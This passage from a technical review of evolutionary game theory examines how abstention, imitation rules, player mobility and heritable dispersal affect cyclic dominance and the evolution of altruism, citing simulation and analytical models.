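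In public goods games with larger groups, by contrast, well-mixed populations can oscillate indefinitely, probably because abstention can shrink a large group until contributing becomes profitable. If the pool is multiplied by 3, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor in a group of five, but 1.5 in a group of two. Abstention can't have this effect in a two-player game, because there is no game if one player abstains.

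On the lattice, all three strategies coexisted for every temptation value between 1.0262 and 2. Below that range, abstainers died out because defectors were too rare to sustain them. Within it, each site cycled repeatedly through the three strategies, but distant sites were at different stages, so the overall shares stayed roughly steady. The average player earned more than an abstainer, but much less than under full cooperation.

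Raising the temptation to defect made defectors rarer. When the temptation is higher, defectors replace cooperators faster, which leaves fewer cooperators to replace abstainers. Abstainers then become more common and replace more of the defectors.

The cycle continues only while all three strategies survive. If one dies out, the outcome depends on which one it is:

| First to die out | What usually follows |
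|---|---|
| Defectors | Cooperators replace the abstainers, provided at least two cooperators are in contact |
| Cooperators | Abstainers replace the defectors |
| Abstainers | The ordinary prisoner's dilemma between cooperators and defectors |

So a broken cycle can end in full cooperation as well as in none.

### How strict imitation breaks the chain

The weak point in the cycle is the step from defectors to abstainers. *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (2020) notes that without cooperators, abstainers earn at least as much as defectors. The payoffs are equal when a defector has only abstainers around it. With σ = 0.5, such a defector and its four neighbours each earn 2.0.

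Under the Fermi rule, a player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff half the time, so the lone defector is as likely to copy an abstainer and vanish as it is to be copied by one. If it is copied, there are two adjacent defectors, who earn nothing from each other and 1.5 each from their other neighbours. A defector in this pair that considers copying an abstainer does so with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993, while an abstainer that considers copying one of the pair does so with a probability of only 0.007. The pair therefore soon shrinks to a single defector, which again has an even chance of vanishing. On average, a lone defector doubles about once before it disappears.

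A lone cooperator among abstainers starts with the same tie, but cooperation can spread if an abstainer copies it. Each of the two cooperators then earns 1 from the other and 1.5 from its other neighbours, or 2.5 in total. The abstainers next to them earn 2.0 and copy them with probability 0.993. About half of all lone cooperators can therefore start a growing cluster. Szabó and Hauert noted in their original paper that noise eliminates solitary defectors and that cooperators need to number at least two to spread.

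Under strict imitation, which removes the noise, a player copies a neighbour only if the neighbour has earned more, so a tie changes nothing. A lone defector among abstainers therefore stays for good, and a lone cooperator never becomes a pair. Abstainers can still break up larger groups of defectors, but each group shrinks only until one defector is left with neighbours who all abstain.

These leftover defectors matter once cooperators begin to spread again. Suppose a growing cluster reaches a lone defector, which then touches two cooperators and two abstainers. With b = 1.4, the defector earns 3.8, while no cooperator next to it can earn more than 3. Defection spreads through the cluster, and abstainers then replace most of the new defectors, leaving a few alone again. If the last adjacent cooperators disappear, the cycle cannot restart. Cardinot and colleagues found that abstention's support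 for cooperation breaks down in this way on a full lattice when players make such strictly rational choices.

The exact tie exists only because an abstainer's partner receives the same payoff as the abstainer. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) studied a version in which the partner gets nothing. A lone defector among abstainers then earns 0 while its neighbours earn 4σ, so even a strict imitator would switch. They used only the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, so they did not test this prediction, but they found cyclic dominance on the lattice. Cooperators survived there only below about b = 1.04 without a profitable option to abstain, but adding one let all three strategies coexist over most of the range up to b = 2.

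This version eliminates defectors more easily but makes it harder for cooperators to return. Two adjacent cooperators among abstainers earn only 1 each, which is less than 4σ when σ is above 0.25. Four cooperators in a square earn 2 each and can persist if σ is below 0.5. This is probably why abstainers took over completely in the simulations once σ passed about 0.52. In a narrow range just below this value, abstainers drove defectors extinct and the few surviving cooperators then took over the lattice.

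### What happens when the players can move

Cardinot and colleagues kept the original payoffs, in which ties do occur, and put the players on a diluted lattice. Success influenced both copying and movement. The noisy version of copying is the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The movement rule has the same form, but it compares a player's average payoff per neighbour, u, with the average of this quantity across its neighbourhood, ū. The player moves to an adjacent empty site with probability

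M = 1 / (1 + exp[(u − ū) / K]).

With strict imitation, the cycle failed on a full lattice but returned on a diluted lattice where players could move. With noisy imitation, the cycle persisted even on the full lattice. Players need empty sites to move, and those sites already break many payoff ties, so they alone might seem to explain the cycle's return under strict imitation. For example, a defector with three abstaining neighbours earns 1.5 and will copy an adjacent abstainer who has four neighbours and earns 2.0.

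However, fixed empty sites do not break every tie. If players occupy 90% of the sites at random, about 28% of them have four neighbours who each have four neighbours too. A lone defector in such a position is as secure as on a full lattice. On sparser lattices few players are in this position, but more live in small clusters that a strategy cannot enter from outside. In both cases players keep the same neighbours, so a defector in a safe place remains safe.

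Movement changes this by letting isolated players drift. A lone defector among abstainers earns an average of exactly σ per neighbour, as do the abstainers around it, however many neighbours each has. The two averages in the movement rule are therefore equal, so the defector moves with probability one half whenever it tries a free site. It wanders until it meets another lone defector. Both then earn less than the abstainers nearby, and one soon copies an abstainer, which reduces the number of defectors. Lone cooperators wander in the same way, but when two meet, they earn more than the abstainers and start to spread.

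Meetings between defectors can remove all but the last defector, which has no other defector to meet. Empty sites probably complete the repair. A moving defector eventually meets an abstainer that has more neighbours than it does, and under strict imitation it becomes an abstainer. Sometimes the defector has more neighbours, and the abstainer copies it instead. Being copied lowers the defector's payoff because it gains a defecting neighbour, whereas a cooperator that is copied gains a cooperating neighbour and earns more. Dilution and movement therefore seem to work together, because empty sites create unequal payoffs and movement exposes every player to them.

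Once players meet, their success influences where they go, though not very strongly. With σ = 0.5, two adjacent defectors who each have two abstaining neighbours and one empty site earn an average of 0.33 per neighbour, against a neighbourhood average of 0.42, and each moves with probability 0.70. Two cooperators in the same position earn 0.67, against 0.58, and each moves with probability 0.30. Defectors therefore tend to separate and cooperators tend to stay together. The separation of defectors makes the cycle slightly harder to restore, because a pair that splits up in time avoids conversion.

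The result is partly a correction of an artefact, as Cardinot and colleagues suggest. Strict imitation causes problems only when payoffs are exactly equal, which rarely happens in nature. A small random element in the payoffs would presumably work as well as movement, but the study shows that modellers who let players move do not need to add one.

### Clusters that cannot reach each other

Movement also kept the simulated populations from freezing at low densities. Below the percolation threshold of about 0.59, each cluster in an immobile population keeps whatever strategies its first members happened to produce. At these densities, Cardinot and colleagues' mobile players reached full cooperation, while at higher densities the restored cycle let all three strategies coexist.

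Full cooperation means that the cycle has stopped, and defectors are the first strategy to disappear. In a sparse population, defectors can eliminate the few cooperators within reach, which leaves them to interact only with abstainers and other defectors. If the defectors disappear while at least two cooperators remain, nothing prevents the cooperators from replacing the abstainers. The surviving cooperators need to move to reach the other clusters.

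Canova and Arenzon (2017), in *Risk and interaction aversion*, studied how dilution affects the voluntary prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule, again with K = 0.1 and with σ = 0.3. They used lattices of up to 2048 by 2048 sites. Below the threshold, immobile players settled into a static pattern despite the noise.

Just above the threshold, at densities between about 0.59 and 0.7, abstainers died out over a wide range of temptations (up to b = 1.5 at density 0.65), and the population behaved as if there had never been any. On a full lattice abstainers disappear only when defectors are rare, but in most of this range defectors were common.

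Canova and Arenzon attribute the loss to how empty sites affect the borders between strategies. Empty sites slow the border between cooperators and defectors, especially when b is low and a defector needs several cooperating neighbours to advance, but they hardly slow the abstainers' advance into defectors. Abstainers therefore need large, connected areas of defectors to survive. In this range of densities the areas of defectors are small and scattered, so abstainers replace the defectors in one area and then have no others within reach.

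When Canova and Arenzon let players move, both failures disappeared. After each round of copying, their players took the same random steps as those of Vainstein and colleagues, with probability m. At b = 1.4, a little movement was enough for all three strategies to coexist, with players continually changing strategy, even at densities far below the percolation threshold. Chance extinctions became likely only at densities of about 0.15 or less. A small m raised the share of cooperators where the immobile population had frozen or lost its abstainers, but made little difference at higher densities. More movement mostly raised the share of abstainers and lowered the shares of cooperators and defectors.

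### Does success need to guide the movement?

All players in Cardinot and colleagues' model follow the same movement rule, so the model can't show whether selection would produce such movement. It also doesn't show whether movement needs to depend on payoffs at all. A player whose payoff ties with those around it moves half the time, as it would in a random walk. Movement may simply be supplying the randomness that previously came from noisy imitation.

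The most direct test would combine strict imitation with random movement. Canova and Arenzon's model has random movement, but its imitation is noisy, so lone defectors never get stuck. Their results do show that random movement is enough to reconnect separate clusters. Only an argument from the movement rule supports the claim that it would also break the tie. Among abstainers, which is where the chain gets stuck, a lone defector has exactly the same chance of moving under the payoff-based rule as under a random walk with m = 0.5. A random walk would therefore very likely restart the chain.

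Canova and Arenzon's random walkers did not reach full cooperation at low density. Abstainers surrounded small groups of cooperators, which waves of defectors wiped out from time to time. Cardinot and colleagues' players, who were more likely to leave when they did badly, did reach full cooperation. The two models also differ in how players copy each other, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters.

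*Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence that leaving bad neighbourhoods is what matters. Players used noisy imitation in a public goods game on a 200 by 200 lattice, with a multiplication factor of 2.5 and an abstainer's payoff of 1. Cooperators and defectors were likely to leave when their recent earnings added up to less than zero, and they also moved at random with a small probability. When that probability was 0.01, cooperation rose with density and reached 100% at a density of 0.28. Above that density, defectors returned and the share of cooperators fell. When players moved at random ten times as often, cooperation peaked at 86%, at a density of 0.1.

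So noisy imitation does not rule out full cooperation at low density, and extra random movement makes it harder to reach. But Zhong and colleagues' rule affects cooperators and defectors differently, even though it looks even-handed. In their game, a cooperator has a negative payoff when fewer than 40% of the participants in its group cooperate, while a defector contributes nothing and can never earn less than zero, so only cooperators ever leave because of poor earnings. Perc and Szolnoki warn about this kind of built-in advantage. Cardinot and colleagues' rule is fairer in this respect because it applies to anyone who does worse than their neighbours.

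### When movement destroys a cycle

Models of rock-paper-scissors seem to point the other way. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, put three species on a square lattice that also had empty sites. An individual can kill a neighbour of the species it dominates, which empties that site, or reproduce into an empty site next to it. It can also swap places with a neighbour or step into an empty site, at a rate ε. They measured mobility as

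M = 2ε / N,

where N is the number of sites. M is proportional to the share of the whole lattice that one individual typically explores in one unit of time, which is about a generation.

At low mobility all three species survived and formed rotating spirals, in which each species chased the next. The spirals' width grew with the square root of the mobility M. When killing and reproduction both happened at rate 1, the spirals outgrew the lattice at a critical mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. Above this value two species died out and the third filled the lattice, with each species equally likely to survive. Reichenbach and colleagues ran simulations on lattices from 20 by 20 to 200 by 200 sites, and the change from coexistence to extinction became sharper as the lattice grew.

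The threshold looks small only because M is relative to the size of the whole population. Rearranging the formula gives a critical rate of movement of ε = MN/2, which is about 2 moves per generation on a 100 by 100 lattice, 9 on a 200 by 200 lattice and 225 on a 1000 by 1000 lattice. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) measures movement as a share of all attempted actions. There, coexistence ended only when that share passed 0.998, or roughly 500 attempts to move for every attempt to do anything else. *Quantifying scale-free behaviors in Rock-Paper-Scissors Models as a function of Mobility* (2025) gives the same scaling, with the rate of movement for a given M growing with the number of sites.

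Reichenbach and colleagues applied this result to *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which compete as in rock-paper-scissors. On a dish 10 cm wide, with ten generations a day, the critical mobility would be about 500 square micrometres per second. In very soft agar the bacteria can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second, so they should lose their diversity there but keep it in firmer agar. By the same formula, doubling the width of the dish would quadruple the critical mobility, so the strains could coexist even in the soft agar.

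These figures remove most of the conflict with the studies of abstention. Canova and Arenzon's players took at most one step per round. On their largest lattice this gives an M of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a thousandth of the rock-paper-scissors threshold. The comparison is loose, because a round of copying is not quite a generation and the voluntary prisoner's dilemma may have a different threshold. But players who step only to adjacent sites on a large lattice are probably far below any such threshold. On a small lattice the same rule could end the cycle, because with 50 by 50 sites one step per round gives an M of 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the rock-paper-scissors threshold.

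Whether movement restores or destroys the cycle therefore depends on how far it mixes the population in the time one strategy takes to replace another. Movement over a few sites brings together players who would otherwise stay apart, and the cycle needs this contact. Coexistence also requires different regions to be at different stages of the cycle, so that a strategy losing in one place is winning in another. If players cross a substantial part of the population within a few generations, all regions go through the cycle together. The swings in numbers then affect the whole population, and eventually one of them eliminates a strategy.

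Szabó and Hauert removed this separation without any movement by linking each player to four randomly chosen others instead of four adjacent ones, which left no distant regions. At b = 1.5 the shares of the three strategies oscillated across the whole network, whereas on the square lattice they were steady. Near b = 1.8 the oscillations grew until one strategy died out. In a network of a million players, about 87% of runs ended with abstainers only and 13% with defectors only.

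Too much mixing should therefore have a more predictable result in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, where a well-mixed population ends in abstention, than in Reichenbach and colleagues' symmetrical game, where any of the three species can win. In Canova and Arenzon's simulations, abstainers increased steadily with m, which fits this prediction, although the populations remained far from well mixed.

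### Adaptive movement in rock-paper-scissors

Later studies have mostly confirmed that fast movement threatens coexistence in cyclic games. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) gives the general explanation that spirals outgrow the system. *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2026) adds food-dependent competition within each species, and still finds coexistence at low and intermediate mobility and a single surviving species at high mobility. In both cases individuals move without regard to their surroundings, so researchers have asked whether more selective movement could preserve coexistence.

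Menezes, Tenorio and Rangel (2022), in *Adaptive movement strategy may promote biodiversity in the rock-paper-scissors model*, gave one species such a rule. Its members subtract the local density of the species that beats them from that of the species they beat, and call the result the attractiveness, A, of the neighbourhood. They then move with probability

m₁ = (m/2)[1 + tanh(−εA)],

where m sets the general level of mobility and ε now stands for the strength of the response. The other two species always move with probability m/2. With ε = 2, a member of the adaptive species moves at about a quarter of the usual rate when A is 0.5, and at nearly twice the usual rate when A is −0.5.

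Menezes and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting on a 100 by 100 lattice. When m was 0.28 or less, adaptive movement by one species made no difference, because coexistence was already secure. Between 0.28 and 0.60 it made coexistence more likely, especially when individuals responded strongly and could sense farther. Above 0.60 it made coexistence less likely, unless only a small part of the species used the rule. The effect reverses near Reichenbach and colleagues' threshold, which on a lattice of this size is about two attempted moves for each attempt to kill. At m = 0.60 an individual of the other species attempts about 1.5.

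The adaptive species held less of the lattice as more of its members used the rule, and the species it preys on became the most common. Menezes and colleagues compare the adaptive species to a predator that overexploits its prey and then suffers from the shortage, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that the prey increased. An ability that looks useful to each individual made its species rarer, so one can't infer from the species' numbers whether selection within it would favour the ability.

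Other movement rules preserve coexistence better at high mobility. *Decoding species coexistence* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Park and colleagues in which individuals of all species moved more in hostile surroundings and less in favourable ones, and the species coexisted robustly even at high mobility. In the paper's own model, where species learn when to move, extinction occurred in fewer than 10% of runs even well above the usual mobility threshold, and no spirals formed. But mobility in that comparison is a baseline that individuals can raise or lower, so a high value does not mean that everyone moves fast. Selective movement may preserve the cycle largely by letting individuals stay put where staying matters.

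### If the tendency to move were inherited

In all these models, players inherit their strategy or species, but the modeller sets the movement rule. Movement may not restore the cycle in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma if players can inherit different tendencies to move. Under strict imitation, a lone defector with four abstaining neighbours is safe as long as nothing around it changes. If it wanders, it may meet another defector or an abstainer with more neighbours, and then it is likely to disappear. Among abstainers, selection should therefore favour defectors who stay where they are, yet restoring the cycle depends most on dislodging these defectors. Among cooperators, selection may favour defectors who move, since defectors run out of victims when their neighbours copy them.

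Staying still would not completely protect a defector, because the abstainers around it could move and leave gaps that break the tie. Canova and Arenzon propose giving abstainers their own movement probability, which would help to separate these effects. The variant ranges from only abstainers moving to only cooperators and defectors moving. If the cycle recovered when only abstainers moved, it would not depend on defectors' mobility, which selection might eliminate.

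## How far and how often do cooperators and defectors evolve to move?

In the simplest models of heritable movement, each individual inherits a level of helping and a rate or distance of movement, and it moves in the same way whatever its neighbours do. Most of these models come from biology, where authors tend to call cooperators altruists and defectors egoists or cheaters. The movement is often dispersal from the birthplace.

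Clustering protects cooperators, which can favor staying, while defectors run out of cooperators to exploit, which can favor traveling. But individuals who stay near their birthplace also compete with their own relatives for places to breed. In the simplest case, this competition cancels everything that altruists gain by staying together.

### Helping relatives and competing with them

In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Taylor (1992) calculated the balance for a population divided into many patches, each with N breeding females. In the asexual version, an altruist gives up c offspring, and the females on her patch, herself included, have b more offspring in total. The mothers then die. Each daughter leaves for a distant patch with probability t, and the daughters on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

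A female's relatedness to a random offspring born on her patch, counting her own, is

R = 1 / [N − (N − 1)(1 − t)²].

It rises as dispersal becomes rarer. With five females per patch, R is 0.2 if all daughters leave and 0.41 if a fifth of them do. So limited dispersal does direct more of the help to relatives. But some of the extra daughters stay and take breeding places from others, many of whom are relatives too. Altruism therefore spreads only if

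−c + bR − (1 − t)²(b − c)R > 0.

The last term is the loss to displaced relatives. An extra daughter stays in her patch with probability 1 − t, and the competitor she displaces was born there with the same probability, so the factor is squared.

Substituting the formula for R reduces the condition to b/N > c, so the dispersal rate drops out. With five females per patch and a fifth of daughters leaving, the benefit would need to be only 2.4 times the cost if displaced relatives didn't matter. Because they do, it must be more than five times the cost, the same as when every daughter leaves. Since b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, helping spreads only when the helper herself gains more than she loses, so it is not really altruism. The rule rb > c gives a different result because it leaves out the displaced relatives. Taylor wrote the paper to explain a simulation by Wilson, Pollock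 and Dugatkin, in which females helped their neighbours on a grid and the dispersal rate also made no difference.

The result depends on when individuals help. Taylor also considered offspring who help one another just before they disperse. The condition is still b/N > c, where N is the number of mothers, but if each of five mothers has ten offspring, 50 individuals now share the benefit. An act that costs the helper 1 and gives the group 6 will spread, although the helper gets back only 0.12. It spreads because a fifth of the group are the helper's siblings, however far they all travel afterwards.

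### What breaks the cancellation

Taylor held the dispersal rate fixed, but selection would act on it even if nobody helped. An offspring that leaves frees a place for a relative, so leaving can be worth a considerable risk. Suppose a share q of dispersers die on the way. The share of offspring that disperse then evolves to

x = 2 / [1 + 2qN + √(1 + 4q²N(N − 1))],

as Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, show in agreement with several earlier models. With one breeder per patch, this is 1/(1 + q), so more than half of the offspring leave even if nearly all of them die. A parent that kept every offspring at home would only have them compete with one another for a single place. Parvinen (2013), in *Joint evolution of altruistic cooperation and dispersal in a metapopulation*, includes other reasons to leave, such as catastrophes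 and chance fluctuations in the size of small populations.

Letting the dispersal rate evolve does not help altruism evolve if all offspring disperse with the same probability. In Kanwal and Gardner's model, offspring help one another before dispersing, and the benefit must still exceed N times the cost, even when dispersal is risky. The result changes if offspring can respond to how crowded their patch is. Selection then favours a rule under which the same number stay on every patch and the rest leave. With five breeders per patch and 40% mortality among dispersers, 23 of every 100 surviving offspring leave an average patch and 77 stay. If altruism raises the number of survivors on one patch to 120, 77 still stay and 43 leave. The extra survivors compete with non-relatives elsewhere, so altruism no longer increases competition among relatives.

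Their formulas give these values for five breeders per patch:

| Dispersers who die | Offspring who disperse | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 40% | 23% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 12% | 2.0 |

If dispersal did not respond to crowding, the last column would be 5.0 throughout. Because it does respond, riskier dispersal keeps more offspring at home, which raises relatedness and lowers the benefit that altruism needs. Kanwal and Gardner checked the result in simulations of 50,000 breeders in which helping and the response to crowding evolved together. In their model, dispersal responds only to the number of individuals in a group, whereas Prigent and Mullon, in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, let it depend on how many groupmates helped.

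Empty space can prevent the cancellation without any such response. Both of these models have a fixed number of breeding places, so one individual's gain is always another's loss. On a diluted lattice, the extra offspring of altruists can fill empty sites instead. Lion and Gandon found in *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism* that altruism can evolve this way, although the sites around altruists fill up and leave less room for their own offspring, which the paper calls an ecological cost. Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann (2003) found in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Altruism in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* that this cost was negligible in a similar model.

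Altruism may also need less protection than Taylor's model implies. *Co-evolution between sociality and dispersal* points out that most such models assume helpers lose more than they get back, whereas for many animals the benefits of living in groups offset much of that loss.

### Altruists who stay and egoists who spread

In *The spatial spread of altruism versus the evolutionary response of egoists*, Koella (2000) first modelled a population in which individuals interacted and dispersed over short, fixed distances. Each individual inherited how much it invested in helping its neighbours. Intermediate levels of investment did not last, and the population split into altruists, who invested heavily, and egoists, who invested little or nothing.

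Koella then let both distances evolve, which produced the local altruists and far-travelling egoists described earlier. The egoists also evolved to interact over longer distances. This kept them common, but altruism still spread about as easily as before. In some cases, altruists who interacted locally and egoists who interacted over long distances formed stable, alternating stripes.

Part of the egoists' advantage comes from interacting over longer distances. In the middle of a stripe of egoists, an individual with a short interaction distance would meet only other egoists and receive no help. One with a longer interaction distance can benefit from the altruists in the next stripe without moving. Because interaction distance and dispersal distance both evolved in this version, we cannot tell how far the egoists would have dispersed if everyone had interacted only with adjacent neighbours.

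### Movement, crowding and help

To see what pushes movement up or down, it helps to separate the pressures on it. Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann (2005), in *Adaptive Evolution of Social Traits*, did this for a model in which individuals live on a network where each site has links to n others. An individual can step to an empty neighbouring site at any age, at rate m, so this is movement throughout life and not dispersal. It can also place offspring in empty neighbouring sites. If space is available, it does so at the rate

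b − νm − κu^γ + help from neighbours.

Here b is the basic birth rate and u is the individual's investment in helping, which raises each neighbour's birth rate by u/n. Moving reduces the mover's birth rate by ν per unit of movement. The constants κ and γ set the size and shape of the cost of helping. Both m and u are heritable, and small mutations change them independently.

Selection favours slightly more helping when

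(1 − 1/n) r > the extra cost of helping.

The factor 1 − 1/n appears because help is useful only to a neighbour with at least one empty site for its offspring, so at most n − 1 of the sites around it can hold helpers. For a rare type of helper, r is the chance that a neighbouring site holds another helper of the same type. Lion and Gandon show that this is the same thing as assortment, because a rare type is almost absent around everyone else. It is approximately

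r = β / [nβ + (n − 1)m],

where β is the birth rate when space is available. Births place relatives next to one another and movement scatters them. With four neighbouring sites, r is 0.25 if nobody moves, 0.14 if individuals try to move as often as they try to reproduce, and 0.05 if they try to move five times as often.

This approximation suits networks with random links better than lattices, where an individual's neighbours are close to one another. Lion and Gandon found that it underestimates assortment even on random networks. When almost every site is occupied and nobody moves, r approaches 1/(n − 1) instead of the predicted 1/n, which for n = 4 is 0.33 instead of 0.25. Le Galliard and colleagues report that a few simulations on a square lattice gave results similar to those on their network.

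Selection on movement depends on three effects. Moving directly reduces the birth rate. It also gives a lineage more open space, because relatives who spread out leave one another room for offspring, and this benefit is greater in crowded surroundings. But an individual with more empty sites around it has fewer neighbours to help it, so moving does more harm when neighbours are more helpful.

Helping therefore favors staying, but it also favors leaving because it raises birth rates and crowds the surroundings. When Le Galliard and colleagues fixed the level of helping and let only movement evolve, movement fell slightly as helping rose from zero, then increased over a wide range. It could fall again at very high levels of helping if the rising cost of helping cut birth rates so much that the population thinned out. When the cost of moving (ν) is above 1/n, movement does not evolve.

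The cost of moving, ν, can determine whether altruism starts to evolve. When nobody helps, each site has four neighbours and movement has reached its evolved rate, the equations of Le Galliard and colleagues imply 4.7 attempted moves per attempted birth if ν is 0.01. Helping can then spread only if each unit of it costs less than 0.04. If ν is 0.1, the rate of movement falls to 0.7, and helping can spread at any cost below 0.12. Helping that costs 0.1 per unit can therefore spread only at the higher value of ν, even though moving gives a helper no chance to choose better neighbours in either case.

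### How the cost of helping shapes the route

Le Galliard and colleagues followed evolution from a selfish, highly mobile ancestor. The outcome depends on γ, which determines whether each additional unit of helping reduces the helper's fitness by less than the previous unit, by the same amount or by more.

| Extra cost as helping increases | What evolves from a selfish, mobile ancestor |
|---|---|
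| Falls (γ below 1) | Movement declines, then altruism waits for a large mutation |
| Stays constant (γ = 1) | Altruism spreads if it is cheap and moving is costly enough |
| Rises slowly (γ just above 1) | Movement declines first, then altruism rises to a high level |
| Rises quickly (γ well above 1) | Altruism rises first but usually stays low, then movement declines |

When γ is below 1, the first small amount of helping lowers an individual's fitness more than any later increase of the same size. A mutant that helps slightly more than its selfish neighbours always loses, and only one that helps much more can succeed. Such a mutant appears sooner where moving greatly lowers fitness, because individuals then move less and a smaller increase in helping is enough. When γ is above 1, the first small amount of helping barely lowers fitness, so some helping evolves even in a very mobile population.

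How much helping evolves can then depend heavily on r. If the extra cost equals (1 − 1/n)r where evolution stops, the final investment u is proportional to r^(1/(γ − 1)). Halving r halves the investment if γ is 2, but cuts it to a thirty-second if γ is 1.2. Crowding strengthens this dependence, because more helping raises birth rates, which raises r. The dependence on r explains the order of events in the two lower rows of the table. When costs rise slowly, helping stays close to zero until movement has declined, and then increases sharply. Helping soon reaches a modest level if costs rise quickly, and later changes in movement do not alter it much.

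In the model, helping can evolve either before or after individuals evolve to stay in one place. When helping evolves first, a substantial amount of it appears while individuals are still mobile and the population is still sparse. Biologists have often assumed that individuals must evolve to stay in one place before they evolve to help.

In the 2003 model, each species had a fixed rate of movement. Under slowly rising costs, altruism reached high levels when movement was low and stayed close to zero when movement was high. At intermediate rates, the result depended on how helpful the ancestor had been. If movement can also evolve, a species that would have remained nearly selfish because it moved too much can become less mobile and then altruistic, even though a mutant that differed only in helping more could not have spread at the start.

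Altruism can also disappear when movement evolves. If helping has a low, constant cost and moving has a low cost, a species that moves little becomes altruistic when its mobility is fixed. When both traits evolve, helping increases at first, but movement also increases and breaks up the clusters until the species is selfish again. With fixed mobility, Le Galliard and colleagues also found that a highly altruistic species could go extinct if environmental change made it more mobile, because selection then reduces the helping that the population may need to sustain itself. In the later model, where both traits evolve, some evolutionary paths also ended in extinction, and others spiralled towards their endpoint, with helping and movement rising and falling on the way.

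### Do more helpful populations move less?

If altruism needs low mobility, populations with more altruism should be less mobile. Le Galliard and colleagues tested this by changing one condition at a time and comparing the levels of altruism and mobility that evolved. They assumed rising costs of helping (γ above 1), which they regard as the more realistic case once altruism has begun to evolve.

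Differences in birth or death rates produced the expected negative correlation, but it was mostly too weak to detect in practice. Differences in the number of neighbouring sites produced a positive correlation, because more neighbouring sites lower r and make the surroundings less crowded, so both helping and movement decline. More surprisingly, the correlation was also positive when populations differed in the penalty for moving, except at very low and very high penalties. A higher penalty favours more altruism, which increases crowding so much that individuals evolve to move more despite the penalty.

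Kanwal and Gardner found the opposite: where more dispersers die, fewer offspring disperse and altruism evolves more easily. Perrin and Lehmann had also found a negative correlation between dispersal and altruism in 2001, in a model with patches of fixed size. Le Galliard and colleagues suggest that this might be because Perrin and Lehmann's individuals recognised their relatives. Kin recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because Kanwal and Gardner's altruists help all their patchmates alike and the correlation is still negative.

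The models of Kanwal and Gardner and of Perrin and Lehmann both fix the number of breeding places, so the number of breeders on a patch stays the same however much individuals help one another. In the model of Le Galliard and colleagues, helping fills empty sites, and the resulting crowding makes movement worthwhile. The sign of the correlation therefore probably depends on whether altruism can make a population denser. This would be easy to test by adding vacant breeding places to the patch models.

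The models agree much more closely on the effect of group size. Smaller patches favour more altruism and more dispersal in Perrin and Lehmann's model, and having fewer neighbours has the same effect in the network model. Kanwal and Gardner's formulas give the same result. If 40% of dispersers die, 49% of offspring disperse from patches with two breeders, and altruism needs a benefit of 1.8 times its cost. With five breeders, 23% disperse and the benefit must be 2.7 times the cost. Smaller groups contain closer relatives, so helping them and dispersing to leave them room are both more worthwhile.

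### Separate rates for cooperators and cheaters

In these models, all individuals of one lineage move at the same rate, however much they help. *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* (Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky, 2008) instead gives each lineage a probability of cooperating and two probabilities of dispersing, one for members who cooperate and one for members who cheat. Cooperators who stay add to a public good and cheaters who stay deplete it, while those who leave do neither. Relatedness follows the same formula as in Taylor's model.

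When the level of cooperation was fixed and dispersal reduced both types' fitness equally, either type could become the main disperser. Cooperators left more readily when they were rare and when cooperating reduced their fitness a lot relative to the benefit it produced, because a few of them could do little for the group by staying. Defectors left more readily when cooperators were common and the public good was productive, because each cooperator that stayed was then valuable to the group and each defector that left stopped using up what its relatives had produced.

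When cooperation also evolved, some runs ended with only cooperators or only cheaters, depending on the starting values. If both types survived, the one with the lower cost of dispersal dispersed and the other stayed. Hochberg and colleagues expect cooperators to have the higher cost of dispersal, because the costs of cooperating should leave them less able to travel. Their general conclusion that cheaters become the dispersers depends heavily on this assumption, because cooperators disperse instead when their cost is lower.

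These cheaters also differ somewhat from the defectors of a lattice game, because one lineage produces both cheaters and cooperators. A cheater that leaves reduces its own fitness and benefits the relatives that remain, so Hochberg and colleagues describe its departure as effectively cooperative. They compare this to a body's division into cells that build it and cells that reproduce. When only a few individuals found each group, its members are close relatives and cheaters are especially likely to leave. Cooperators are sometimes rarer in these groups, even though selection for helping relatives is stronger.

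### When one population splits in two

Cheating and leaving can also become associated between lineages, even if all the lineages start out alike. Prigent and Mullon list several models in which gradual evolution produces cooperators who stay and defectors who disperse.

This can happen on patches like Taylor's. In one example, each patch has eight individuals, who play a game in pairs. An individual that helps gains 0.05 and gives its partner 1.95. If both help, each receives the sum of these amounts minus 0.55, because the benefits overlap. Individuals inherit a probability of helping and a probability of dispersing, and 10% of dispersers die.

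The population first evolves towards a single type that helps 9% of the time and disperses 45% of the time. As in Taylor's model, limited dispersal does not change the level of helping from that in a well-mixed population. There, helping and not helping give equal payoffs when partners help with probability 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

But this type does not last. A mutant that disperses slightly less than average spends more of its life among relatives, so it does better by helping slightly more. One that disperses more usually meets strangers, so it does better by helping less. Lineages with either combination of traits do better than the average type, and the population splits into helpful stayers and selfish dispersers. In this model, the population does not split if only one of the traits can evolve.

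The split is more likely when groups are small, few dispersers die, helping gives the partner a large benefit, and the benefits overlap little when both partners help. If 25% of dispersers die instead of 10%, the population keeps a single average type, although individuals who help more still tend to disperse slightly less. Sexual reproduction can also prevent the split, because it produces offspring that help and disperse or that cheat and stay. But if the mixing of genes can also evolve, selection favours genes that keep helping linked to staying and cheating linked to dispersing, and the split occurs.

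### Why the models disagree about who moves more

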